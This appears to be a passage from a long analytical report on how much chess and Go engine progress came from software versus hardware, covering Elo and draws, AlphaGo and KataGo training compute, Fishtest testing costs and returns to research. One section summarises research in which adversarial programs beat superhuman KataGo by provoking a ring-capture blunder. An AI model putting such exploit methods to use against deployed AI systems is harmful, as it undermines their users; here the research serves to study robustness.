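In each row, the stronger engine wins 19 games for every one it loses, but its lead falls from 315 Elo to 6 as the share of draws rises. If 90% of games are draws, even an engine that never loses leads by only 35 Elo.

Real matches show the same effect. *Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11* (mmt, 2020) reports a match that a TalkChess member ran between Leela Chess Zero and a copy with half the time. The copy with more time won 158 games, lost 16 and drew 826, so it won 91% of the decisive games but led by only 50 Elo. In the first row of the Houdini 3 test, the copy with twice the nodes won 92% of the decisive games and led by 303 Elo. The two matches differ mainly in the share of games drawn, which was 83% for Leela and 16% for Houdini.

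In an earlier thread on the same forum, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, one member suggested that gains per doubling fall partly because the Elo formula handles draws badly. Adam Hair agreed. He had played the engine Gaviota against a copy allowed twice as many nodes, and when he left out the draws, the gains shrank much less as the level of play rose.

"Much less" still means some shrinkage, which Houdini's results also show. In the first row of the table, the copy with more nodes won 11 games for each one it lost. In the last row, it won just under 4 for each loss. Draws therefore explain only part of the fall in Houdini's gain per doubling, because the advantage from extra nodes also shrank in decisive games.

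A rating ceiling can have the same mixed origin. Komodo's expected ceiling of 3700 to 3800, which duncan and Laskos discussed, is the level at which it would draw every game against itself. Above it, a match between two copies could not detect an improvement, even if the copy with more time found better moves. But the improvement also has no effect on results from the normal starting position if every game from it ends in a draw.

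### Unbalanced openings and normalised Elo

Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting each game from a position that favours one side. Pohl (2026) maintains a widely used collection of such openings, called UHO. The engines play every opening twice, swapping colours, so each gets the better side once. Two equally strong engines should usually tie the pair of games, with two draws or one win each. A stronger engine may win from the better side and draw from the worse one, scoring 1.5 points out of 2.

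With openings like these, individual losses are weak evidence of an engine's relative strength, because an engine can lose a game from a bad position and still tie the pair. Next Chess Move (2025) recorded a 20,000-game match on UHO openings in which the stronger engine lost 2,260 games but only 312 of the 10,000 pairs. Its lead was 106 Elo when each game was scored separately and 232 Elo when each pair was scored as one game.

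The Stockfish project uses a measure called normalised game-pair Elo, which ignores tied pairs:

N = 100 × log₁₀((2a + b) / (2y + x)).

Here a, b, x and y are the numbers of pairs in which the newer engine scored 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 points, respectively. In the long match from balanced openings, version 17 scored 2 points in 1,196 pairs, 1.5 in 12,279, 0.5 in 131 and 0 in none. The fraction is 14,671/131, or about 112, so N is 205.

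Each of the project's four matches between versions 17 and 14 at equal time had 35,840 pairs.

| Time per side | Openings | Tied pairs | Pairs won for each pair lost | Ordinary Elo | Normalised Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s + 0.1 s | Balanced | 45% | 31 | 108 | 155 |
| 60 s + 0.6 s | Balanced | 62% | 103 | 72 | 205 |
| 10 s + 0.1 s | Unbalanced | 18% | 65 | 165 | 185 |
| 60 s + 0.6 s | Unbalanced | 15% | 156 | 164 | 221 |

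When the games got longer, version 17's lead from balanced openings fell by a third in ordinary Elo, from 108 to 72. Its lead from unbalanced openings hardly changed, and on the normalised scale its lead rose with both sets. The long balanced result includes only 131 lost pairs, but chance variation in that number would change the normalised figure by less than 10 points, and the figure rose by 50. The drop in ordinary Elo therefore looks like an effect of draws, not a sign that the new software worked less well.

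Normalised Elo also has a weakness. A chess engine can usually survive one small mistake, so as play improves, the weaker engine may stop winning game pairs long before the stronger one does. The ratio of pairs won to pairs lost might then rise even if the stronger engine's underlying advantage stayed the same.

Unbalanced openings also change what a match measures, because they test how well an engine exploits or defends positions that good players might avoid. Someone who cares only about results from the normal starting position can reasonably say that a gain no longer has practical value if the games are drawn anyway. But the unbalanced games are better evidence of whether the newer program still finds better moves with more time.

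### Measuring the gain in time

The fixed-strength saving here is the extra time the older engine needs for an even match. It doesn't depend on the rating scale, because an even match is a 50% score under any definition of Elo. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long as version 17 to play equally well in the short games and about 16 times as long in the long games, according to the project.

The second figure is an extrapolation, because the project's matches gave version 17's opponent at most eight times as much time. At that ratio, version 17 still led by 46 Elo from unbalanced openings and by 7 from balanced ones. Its normalised lead from unbalanced openings fell from 98 at four times to 50 at eight, and another drop of that size would bring it almost to zero at 16 times. Even without the extrapolation, the measured results put the factor above eight, so version 17 saved more computation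 in the long games than in the short ones.

The newer engine's Elo lead can stay the same while the time it saves grows, because each doubling of time helps the older engine less in long games. Quadrupling version 14's time cut its deficit by 124 Elo in the short games from unbalanced openings, but by only 76 in the long games. Version 14 therefore needed more doublings in the long games to close the same gap of about 165 points.

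If the newer engine's gain were confined to small budgets, the older engine would need less and less extra time to catch up as games got longer, until it needed none. The two engines would then win about the same number of pairs of games, and unbalanced openings would not restore the newer engine's lead. If draws were only hiding the gain, the older engine would continue to need at least as much extra time. The fall in version 12's lead from 168 points to 90 fits either explanation, because ratings at equal time cannot distinguish between them.

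The matches between versions 14 and 17 cover only a small part of the range that matters for peak strength. At a million nodes per second, an engine searches about 100 million nodes in a 60-move game at the long time limit. The Stockfish project puts budgets in the top computer tournaments at up to 500 billion nodes, about 5,000 times as many. The two time limits in the project's test are less than three doublings apart, while the largest tournament budget is about twelve doublings above the longer limit.

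## What the Go record adds

Go avoids two difficulties with the chess evidence. White usually gets 7.5 points for moving second, and the half point rules out ties, so draws can't hide a stronger program's advantage. Go programs also stayed well below the best humans for decades while computers got faster, then overtook them soon after a change of method. Go is therefore a likely place to look for a case where new software raised peak performance and faster hardware did not.

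### Go programs before AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board and score points for the territory they surround. After one move each, there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. Unfinished positions are also hard to score with a formula, because a group of stones that looks safe may be captured fifty moves later.

From 2006, programmers got around this with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays it out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. It keeps these counts for every move it tries and runs most new playouts through the moves that have done best, while occasionally trying neglected ones. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) credits the method with bringing programs to 1 dan, an advanced amateur rank, on the small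 9×9 board.

More playouts make such a program stronger. Grace collected tests of three programs in which each doubling of the playouts added about 100 Elo, with smaller gains at higher playout counts. A 2008 experiment tested two of them, MoGo, which was among the best programs of the time, and FatMan, which was much weaker. To start them at about the same strength, the tester gave MoGo 64 playouts per move and FatMan 1,024, then kept doubling both.

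MoGo's better software therefore let it match FatMan at the starting level with one-sixteenth as many playouts, though not necessarily in one-sixteenth of the computing time. If both programs then gained the same strength from every doubling of playouts, FatMan could always have kept up by using 16 times as many, which would be a sideways shift. Grace's figure of about 100 Elo is too coarse to show whether FatMan's gains ran out sooner.

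She found that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and that hardware plausibly accounted for half of the improvement. Progress was uneven. In the Ing Challenge, where the year's best program played strong young humans, the handicap a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change during another three years. The program Zen gained close to one rank a year on a Go server between 2009 and 2013. Tree search seems to have maintained the earlier pace more than it changed it.

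Thompson and colleagues estimated the effect of hardware from 104 results since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo, or about 74 per doubling. Computing power accounted for 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in their chess data, so software may explain more of the variation in Go. They interpret the relationship as causal because engineers have shown by experiment that more computation improves play, but that finding doesn't confirm the 246 Elo estimate. Later programs had both faster machines and better methods, so a regression on computing power alone attributes some of the gains from better methods to hardware.

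### How AlphaGo combines networks with search

AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, kept the tree search but used neural networks to guide it. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, which directs the search towards a few sensible moves. A value network estimates who will win from the positions the search reaches.

At each step down the tree, the later versions choose the move with the highest value of

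Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached after the move, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 40%, 60 visits and an average value of 0.52. Move B has a probability of 10%, 4 visits and an average value of 0.50. With c = 1.1, A gets a bonus of 0.07 for a score of 0.59, and B gets a bonus of 0.22 for a score of 0.72, so the search tries B next. A move with a probability of 0.1% would get a bonus of only 0.01 even if the search had never tried it. The program can therefore ignore most legal moves without a programmer writing a rule for which ones to ignore.

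The first AlphaGo learned its policy from human experts' moves, improved it through self-play, and used fast playouts alongside a value network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which uses neither human games nor playouts. It starts from random play and has one network that produces both the move probabilities and the value.

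Zero improves because its search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own. The program plays itself using search, then adjusts the network to match the search's moves more closely and to predict the results of the games more accurately. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

### Stronger play on fewer chips

Silver and colleagues rated the versions in a tournament with five seconds per move. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

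| Version | Playing hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, October 2015) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, March 2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0, January 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| Zero's network without search | – | 3,055 |

Zero was rated 1,446 points higher than Lee and ran on a twelfth as many chips. Chip counts are a crude measure of computing power, but each of Zero's chips would have to be twelve times as fast as Lee's to make up the difference. By Thompson and colleagues' regression, a twelvefold cut in computing power should have lowered the rating by about 265 points.

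These ratings could exaggerate the gaps in strength, as ratings from games between related programs tend to. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players, because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Direct matches support the ranking of the programs. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 with two hours per side.

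At least between Master and Zero, the gain also showed no sign of fading with more thinking time. The five-second ratings put the full version of Zero 327 points above Master, which predicts a score of 87%. Zero scored 89% in a 100-game match with two hours per side.

More hardware alone probably could not have taken the older methods as far. DeepMind (2017) put Crazy Stone, a leading program before AlphaGo, at about 1900. At 100 Elo per doubling, Crazy Stone would need about 340,000 times the compute to reach Lee's rating and about eight billion times to reach Zero's. Those are probably underestimates, because gains per doubling were already shrinking in the tests Grace collected. They also extrapolate far beyond anything tested, but even if they were a thousand times too high, Zero's level would still be out of reach in practice.

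Silver and colleagues isolated the effect of network design by training four networks on the same two million self-play games and giving each the same search and five seconds per move. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older design with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained more than 600 Elo. Combining the policy and value networks into one gained around another 600, partly because one network takes less computation to run than two. Both gains came with the hardware held fixed during play, though the networks may have needed different amounts of computation to train.

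### What the training cost

Before AlphaGo Zero could play with little computing power, it needed a very large amount for training. The 40-day training run produced 29 million games, and the program examined 1,600 positions in about 0.4 seconds for each move. Assuming 200 moves per game, that is about 74 years of continuous play, which DeepMind fitted into 40 days by running many games at once. Its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, took about 41 TPU-years for its main Go run. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaZero's training took 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations.

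So better ideas can't explain the whole rise from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero. But Lee's training took several months, and Zero overtook it after 36 hours. Without knowing how much hardware Lee's training used, we can't tell whether Zero's took more or less computation. Crazy Stone couldn't have made comparable use of that much computation. Its programmers could have run 74 years of games, but the program had no large network to store what it learned from them. The new method raised peak performance partly by making a new use of hardware possible.

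The last row of the table shows that Zero's trained network, without any search, played within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan on 176 GPUs. Search added another 2,130 points. A program that examines 1,600 positions in 0.4 seconds can examine about 20,000 in five seconds. That is about 14 doublings from a single position, so search added roughly 150 Elo per doubling on average. Training had replaced the search that Fan needed to play at about that level, but Zero still needed its own search for superhuman play.

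Andy Jones measured this exchange between training compute and playing compute in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained AlphaZero-style players for Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, ten times the training compute let a player keep the same strength with about a fifteenth of the playing compute. Playing compute can't be cut any further once the player examines only one position per move.

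Jones chose small Hex boards partly because he could compare his players with a program that plays them perfectly. On each board, strength rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute and then levelled off at perfect play. Past that point, more training or search can't improve play, and a better algorithm can only reduce the compute needed to play perfectly.

Full-size Go is too large to solve, so no one knows how strong perfect play would be. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compares KataGo with perfect play on specially built endgame puzzles that an exact solver can handle, varying both the network and the amount of search. These puzzles cover only the last part of a game, so the results don't measure how many Elo points remain to be gained in the opening and middlegame.

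### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

KataGo is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's general method but learns with much less computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it for 19 days on about 27 V100 graphics processors, or 1.4 GPU-years. Its main rival, Facebook's AlphaZero reproduction ELF OpenGo, had used 2,000 of the same processors for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, which is about 50 times as much.

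Processor time also depends on how well a team uses its machines, so Wu made a second comparison. He estimated how many positions each program had evaluated in self-play and weighted each position by the size of the network that evaluated it. This also gave a factor of about 50. To check that KataGo had reached ELF's level, he ran three matches of 400 games between them on a single processor, with limits on either positions searched or seconds per move. KataGo won between 239 and 254 games in each match, a lead of 69 to 96 Elo.

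Wu then removed one improvement at a time from KataGo, trained each resulting version for about two days, and estimated how much more training it needed than the full program to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | How it helps | Saving in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | Yields more finished games for the same computation | 1.37× |
| Forced tries of unusual moves, removed from the training data if they fail | Explores without teaching the network bad moves | 1.25× |
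| Global pooling | Lets each part of the network use information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Gives the network more to learn from each position | 1.30× |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Shows which part of the board the network misjudged | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Supplies facts the network would otherwise have to learn | 1.55× |

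The saving in the first row comes from varying the length of the search from turn to turn. The value part of the network learns from the single result of each game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy part learns better from long searches. KataGo at first searched 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and it trained the policy part only on the long searches. The average was 225 positions per turn, so the same computation produced more than two and a half times as many games as searching 600 every time.

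The six factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu attributed some of the difference from ELF to engineering. He also suspected that 9.1 was too low, because his test runs were short and several improvements had little effect early in training but more later. The factor of 50 therefore fairly describes KataGo's advantage over ELF, but it is a poor measure of how much KataGo's new ideas contributed.

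Leela Zero, a volunteer project, was a more efficient rival, and KataGo's training was only about 10 times as efficient. Bugs in Leela's early training make that factor too high, but two other things make it too low: Leela's final network was twice as large as KataGo's, and Wu did not count the computation behind the stronger games that Leela borrowed from ELF. A factor near 10 agrees with the product of the gains from the six improvements. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a paper on KataGo's weaknesses discussed below, puts KataGo's advantage over ELF at "several orders of magnitude", which is more than Wu measured.

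The last two rows, which rely on the rules and tactics of Go, contribute a factor of about 2.6 to the 9.1. The other four improvements multiply to 3.6, and Wu thought they might transfer to other learning problems. He also thought the score and ownership predictions used a general method, which is to teach the network to predict the parts of an outcome when that outcome is the sum of many parts.

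### From cheaper training to stronger play

More efficient training raises peak performance only if developers use the computation they save to build a stronger program, as KataGo's developers did. Their second long run, from December 2019 to June 2020, included further improvements and surpassed the 2019 network after 12 to 14 days on 28 processors. They estimate that the new training was 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as the old. After passing the 2019 network, they continued the run to a total of 157 training days.

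Both runs included networks of 20 blocks, so they can be compared fairly at that size. The 2019 run's final 20-block network was rated 908 Elo. The 2020 run's reached 1645 on the same scale, searching the same number of positions per move. The program gained 737 Elo with almost no change in the compute needed to play.

Most of that gain came from more training. Based on the developers' account of the processors in use, the 2020 run took about 6,700 GPU-days, 13 times as many as the 2019 run's roughly 510. That increase is 3.7 doublings, and an efficiency gain of 1.5 to 2 times adds another 0.6 to 1. By this estimate, better software supplied between a seventh and a fifth of the increase in effective training.

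The comparison with ELF gives a different answer. ELF's training took about 27,000 GPU-days, four times as many as KataGo's 2020 run. Wu's matches put ELF 69 to 96 Elo below KataGo's 2019 network, or at roughly 830 on this scale. The 2020 network of the same size was therefore about 800 Elo stronger than ELF with a quarter of the training compute, assuming its processors were no faster than ELF's. Peak performance rose without an increase in either kind of compute, so more hardware cannot explain the gain.

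This is the clearest case in either game of more efficient training followed by a higher peak, but the evidence has weaknesses. KataGo's ratings come mostly from games between KataGo networks, and the developers warn that a 400-point gap might not produce the ten wins per loss that the Elo formula predicts. The small 2020 network learned from games that larger networks had played, so its strength reflects the whole run. The developers experimented with outside data in the last 40 days, although the network had reached a rating of 1529 before then.

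It is unclear whether ELF's method would have caught up with more training. If KataGo's 50-fold saving in computation held at higher levels of play, and the later improvements added another factor of 1.5 to 2, ELF's method would have needed 75 to 100 times the computation of the 2020 run, or roughly 1,400 to 1,800 GPU-years. A large company could have paid for that, but no volunteer project could. The new software would then have raised the strongest play available to the public, even though it only reduced the computation needed to reach a given strength.

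Nobody continued ELF's training far enough to find out. Its developers chose a final network from slightly before the end of their run, which suggests that the last days of training brought no further improvement, but KataGo's records show that such a pause can be misleading.

| Network in the 2020 run | Day 47 | Day 117 | Day 145 | Day 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | 1346 | 1529 | 1539 | 1645 |
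| 40 blocks | 1406 | 1687 | 1690 | 1919 |

Between days 117 and 145, each network gained 10 points or less. The developers then reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. In the next 12 days, the smaller network gained 106 points and the larger one 229. Someone who had stopped training on day 145 could have concluded that the method had reached its limit.

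The larger network's rating overstates its advantage, because these ratings allow every network the same number of positions, and a 40-block network takes about twice as long to evaluate each one. Training also reduced the computation needed during play. A 15-block network from 2020 reached 935, slightly above the 2019 network with 20 wider blocks, while needing about 42% as much computation per position by Wu's measure. Within a year, the project had both reduced the computation needed to play at its old level and reached a higher peak.

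### Better search and the networks up to 2026

KataGo's developers also improved the search without retraining the networks. According to KataGo's notes for version 1.3, the program had explored too few alternatives in long searches. The fix began to matter above about 3,000 playouts and might be worth close to 100 Elo at 20,000 visits, even with older networks. *KataGo v1.7.0 is released* describes another change that seemed to add 20 to 60 Elo to many different networks.

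Both figures are the developer's rough estimates. They matter because an old network running a new search has the same training as before, so hidden training compute can't explain the gain. The version 1.3 correction also worked best at large budgets, which is where an improvement must work to raise peak performance.

In November 2020 KataGo moved to a public run, in which volunteers generate the games, starting from the previous run's best network. Its training site lists 1,271 contributors and more than 73 million training games since then, compared with 4.2 million games in the 2019 run. By 2022 the latest networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times as much as the network that beat ELF. When extending the curve, it makes sense to plot strength against the logarithm of the training data, as a participant in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* advised,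 because each further gain takes more additional data than the last.

Along with more training, KataGo got a new training method and a new network design. The notes for version 1.16.5 describe a method called Muon that "trains a lot faster" than the project's earlier ones. That version also added experimental support for transformers, the network design behind large language models, and by autumn 2026 the official networks had switched to this design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis with the same number of playouts and at essentially the same speed.

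If that is right, Go software was still getting stronger with the same amount of compute during play ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But the company gives no Elo figure and benefits if its customers see an improvement. A comparison at equal speed also doesn't show how much training the new network needed. The gains since 2020 therefore support the direction of the earlier result but don't provide a second clean measurement of it.

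### Beating a superhuman program without playing well

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows a limit to the assumption made so far that a high rating means strong play in general. The researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which stayed fixed while the attacker searched for its weaknesses. The attacker learned to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then capture all of it, which worked because KataGo failed to detect the danger until too late.

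FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an attack that won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network without search, which plays at the level of a top-100 European player. The attack also won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level. By the Elo formula, a 97% score means a lead of about 600 points, but the attacker doesn't play Go well. It wins by provoking one kind of blunder, and human experts have learned to do the same.

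A single rating can't describe this, because under a rating system a player who beats a strong opponent should also beat weaker ones. KataGo's gains over ELF and its own earlier versions are real in ordinary games, which is what the ratings measure, but they don't show that it had become harder to beat for someone looking for its worst mistakes. The weakness survived thousands of GPU-days of self-play, probably because such rings rarely appeared in those games.

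Later attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a network with a different design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the same ring.

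## Whether the software gains themselves needed more computing power

When an old engine plays a new one on the same machine, both have the same computing power during the match, but the new engine's programmers may have used far more to develop it. Programmers need computing power to test which changes help and to produce training data for neural networks. If they could not have found the improvements without that extra power, faster hardware is partly responsible for the software gains, even those measured on equal machines.

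### How Fishtest decides on a change

Stockfish's developers test their changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's guide to the network, each volunteer's machine downloads the code for the current and modified engines, compiles both, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. The server combines the batches and determines when to end the test. New neural networks go through the same short and long tests as code changes.

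The short test compares two possibilities, that a change gains 2 points on Fishtest's scale (about 1 ordinary Elo) and that it gains nothing. The test stops when the results favour one over the other by about 19 to 1, which is when the logarithm of that ratio, starting from zero, reaches +2.94 or −2.94. A good change makes the logarithm drift upwards, but so slowly that chance affects it more than the drift does for tens of thousands of games.

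Suppose the true gain equals one of the two assumed values. The average length of the test is then about

N = 5.3 × (s / d)²

games, where d is the difference in expected score between the two assumptions and s is the standard deviation of one game's score. One Elo changes the expected score by 0.00144, and s is about 0.25 when the server scores games in pairs, so N is about 160,000. The same method gives the average length for other true gains.

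| True gain of the change | Average number of games |
|---|---|
| −10 Elo | 8,500 |
| 0 Elo | 160,000 |
| 0.5 Elo | 260,000 |
| 1 Elo | 160,000 |
| 10 Elo | 9,300 |

Tests of clearly good or clearly bad changes finish quickly, and most of the computing goes into testing borderline changes. A test for gains half as large takes four times as many games, because the number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

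Scoring games in pairs already shortens these tests, and Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the saving as substantial. The server also checks for volunteers' machines whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's.

Stronger engines need more games to test a change. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* suggests testing a gain of 10 points against zero for most engines, 5 for the top 200 and 3 for the top 30, while Stockfish uses 2 in its short test. If these are on the same scale, Stockfish needs 25 times as many games per test as an ordinary engine. Fishtest's creator, Gary Linscott, said in TalkChess' *sprt and margin of error* that he had also designed Fishtest's early tests to detect small improvements, and that someone expecting gains of 60 or 70 Elo would choose different settings.

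Fishtest's capacity grew to meet the demand. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found in *Estimating Idea Production* that the number of tests it completed per day rose by about 23% a year. Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)* puts the total by June 2026 at more than 10 billion games and 20,200 years of processor time. That averages about 1,500 processor cores running continuously since Fishtest began in 2013. Stockfish gained 120 Elo in Fishtest's first twelve months. In 2025, the announcement of version 17.1 called reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine".

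### The same tests on a 1995 computer

A game in the short test takes one core about 30 seconds, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*. A test of 160,000 games therefore takes one core 56 days, or 1,500 cores a little under an hour.

A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 needed about 50 seconds to search as many nodes as a modern core searches for one move of that test. With 60 moves a side, a game would have lasted 100 minutes, and the whole test would have taken 30 years on one machine. A thousand Pentiums would have needed 11 days for each proposed change, including those that narrowly fail. All of Fishtest's testing to June 2026 would have taken around four million Pentium-years, assuming that its average core is 200 times as fast as the Pentium.

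In a week, a programmer with one such PC could have played about 100 games at that depth, with a margin of error of about 50 Elo either way. That many games would have been enough to detect singular extensions, which were worth about 60 Elo to Stockfish in 2018, or a change as large as NNUE, but not a change of 1 or 2 Elo. A hundred changes of 1 Elo add up to about as much as NNUE's initial gain.

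The programmer could have played faster games instead. At half a second per move, the Pentium would search about 3,100 nodes per move and finish a game in a minute, so 160,000 games would take 111 days. Small improvements are also easier to detect at low node counts. In the Houdini 3 matches, doubling the node count raised playing strength more than twice as much at 2,000 nodes as at 256,000. Even after allowing for the extra noise from fewer draws, a tester would need only about a third as many games. With a few PCs, testing each change would take a week or two.

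So programmers in 1995 could have detected small gains, but only by testing in games with far shallower searches than tournament games. The same Pentium searched about 360 times as many nodes per move at tournament speed as it did in half-second moves. Stockfish's developers have found settings that lose about 14 Elo in short games and gain about 16 in very long ones, even though the time limits in their short and long tests differ by much less than a factor of 360. A programmer who chose changes by testing them with half-second moves would have kept many that didn't help in tournament play and rejected some that did.

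### The computation behind the networks

The gain from NNUE was large enough to detect without Fishtest's precision, but producing the scored positions used to train the network took computing power. Stockfish's first networks learned from positions scored by Stockfish's own searches. In 2021 the developers began using data from Leela Chess Zero, whose volunteers generate training games on graphics cards for their own, much larger network and publish the data under an open licence.

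In April 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) described an NNUE network trained on a few days' output from one of the project's runs. By June, Stockfish was using a network trained on Leela's data, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021). Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) records that the training ran for 200 rounds. The engine programmer Connor McMonigle said in TalkChess' *NNUE training set generation* that Leela had supplied the scores for most of the positions used to train Stockfish 14's network.

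The amount of data also grew. A participant in the TalkChess thread *Leela data worth +20 elo* said that older networks did well with 600 million positions, while the newer design, which is almost like eight networks in one, needed at least 10 billion.

In *Games for Training NNUE?*, Maughan, a hobbyist, wanted 2 million games, or about 150 million positions, for his own engine. He estimated that at 30 seconds a side, his six-core laptop would need 231 days. At that rate, 10 billion positions would take about 250 years on a single core and about 50,000 years on the 1995 Pentium. Stockfish's developers also use much quicker searches to generate data, but even if these took a hundredth of the computing, the Pentium would still need 500 years. Leela's scores take more computing than Maughan's, since each comes from a search with a large network.

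Storage would also have been an obstacle in 1995, when a home PC's disk held around one gigabyte. Gian-Carlo Pascutto's dataset *stoofvlees data*, which he used for his own engine, includes seven months of Leela's training data from 2024, and each month takes up 72 to 176 gigabytes after conversion.

Leela's volunteers would have run those games anyway, so Stockfish's developers got the data with almost no extra computing. But a programmer in 1995 who knew the design of NNUE would have had no practical way to train it at this scale. NNUE therefore depended on hardware more than the improvements found through Fishtest, many of which slower computers would have delayed but not ruled out. Go programs depend on hardware even more, since KataGo's networks had taken over 15,000 GPU-days of training by 2022.

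### Computing power and strength since 1957

Thompson and colleagues approached the history from the other side and asked how closely playing strength had followed the computing power used in play. Their chess record runs from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. It uses games against humans up to 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship afterwards. From 31 observations they estimated

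Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions searched per second).

A program that searches a million positions per second should therefore have a rating of about 2,530, rising to 2,772 at ten million and 3,014 at a hundred million. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same 242 points. Deep Blue's designers had used a similar figure of 200 points. The estimate for Go was almost the same. In weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, Thompson and colleagues also found that steady gains took exponential growth in computing power.

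Across the five fields, computing power accounted for between 49% (Go) and 94% (three-day weather forecasts) of the variation in performance. The figure for chess was 88%, but this probably does not mean that software contributed only 12% of the progress, since new versions gain hundreds of Elo on unchanged machines.

The percentages measure how closely the ratings follow a line fitted to computing power, not how much of the progress computing power caused. Suppose computing power doubles every two years, each doubling adds 40 Elo to an unchanged program, and better software adds 20 Elo a year on an unchanged machine. Ratings then rise by 80 Elo with every doubling. A regression on computing power alone would find a gain of 80 Elo per doubling and explain 100% of the variation, even though half the gain came from software. Such a regression cannot separate the effects of two things that both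 grow steadily over time.

Computing power in Go grew by 95% a year after 1990. At 246 Elo points per tenfold increase, that predicts a gain of about 71 Elo a year. Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo a year over a somewhat longer period, so computing power would account for about 85% of the trend. The 49% figure is lower because programs with similar hardware differed widely in strength.

As a check, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in strength with changes in computing power, which removes any upward trend the two share. In Go the estimate held up fairly well, at 209 points, though computing power explained only 24% of the variation in the changes. In chess the estimate fell to 93 points, and computing power explained 3%. The chess check had a typical error of 1,766 Elo, about three quarters of the entire rise since 1957, so it is too noisy to support or undermine the main result.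 They also point out that comparing changes is a harsh test, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

They argue that the link is causal anyway, partly because people kept paying for bigger machines. They concede that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, because spending on chess hardware peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, while the engines kept getting stronger.

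They credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", so the 88% includes adaptation to larger computers. It also includes some of the effect of research compute, because the cheaper chips that let engines search more positions also let programmers play more test games. Read this way, the result is compatible with large software gains at fixed hardware. Running a 2020 engine on a 2005 computer isolates the software gain, but part of that engine's quality still comes from developing it with 2020 computers.

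### Returns to research in Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues tried to measure how much progress Stockfish's developers got for their research effort. They used a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is software efficiency, or how many times less compute the current Stockfish needs than the starting version to play equally well. The left side is the growth rate of A. I is research input, measured by the number of tests Fishtest completed per day. θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress goes with more research, and β sets how much harder progress gets as the software improves.

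From 255 measurements of Stockfish's progress, they estimated λ at 0.392, which means that doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by 31%. They estimated β at 0.476, so each doubling of efficiency would slow progress by 28%. The ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If Fishtest permanently doubled its tests, Stockfish would eventually be 2^0.83, or about 1.8, times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

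The value r = 1 matters when software does its own research. Suppose research input is proportional to efficiency, because the same computers running better software get more research done. Replacing I with a constant times A makes the right side of the equation proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement then speeds up the next if r is above 1, since λ is larger than β, but progress slows if r is below 1, even though the software doing the research keeps improving. The Stockfish figures give an exponent of −0.084, so a tenfold gain in efficiency would lower the growth rate by about 18%.

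The estimate of r = 0.83 is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so it doesn't rule out a value above 1. A simpler method, dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in its tests, gives r = 2.4, but it works only when both have been growing steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted a model that allows for random variation and rare large jumps, because NNUE produced such a jump in 2020.

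### How many Elo a doubling is worth

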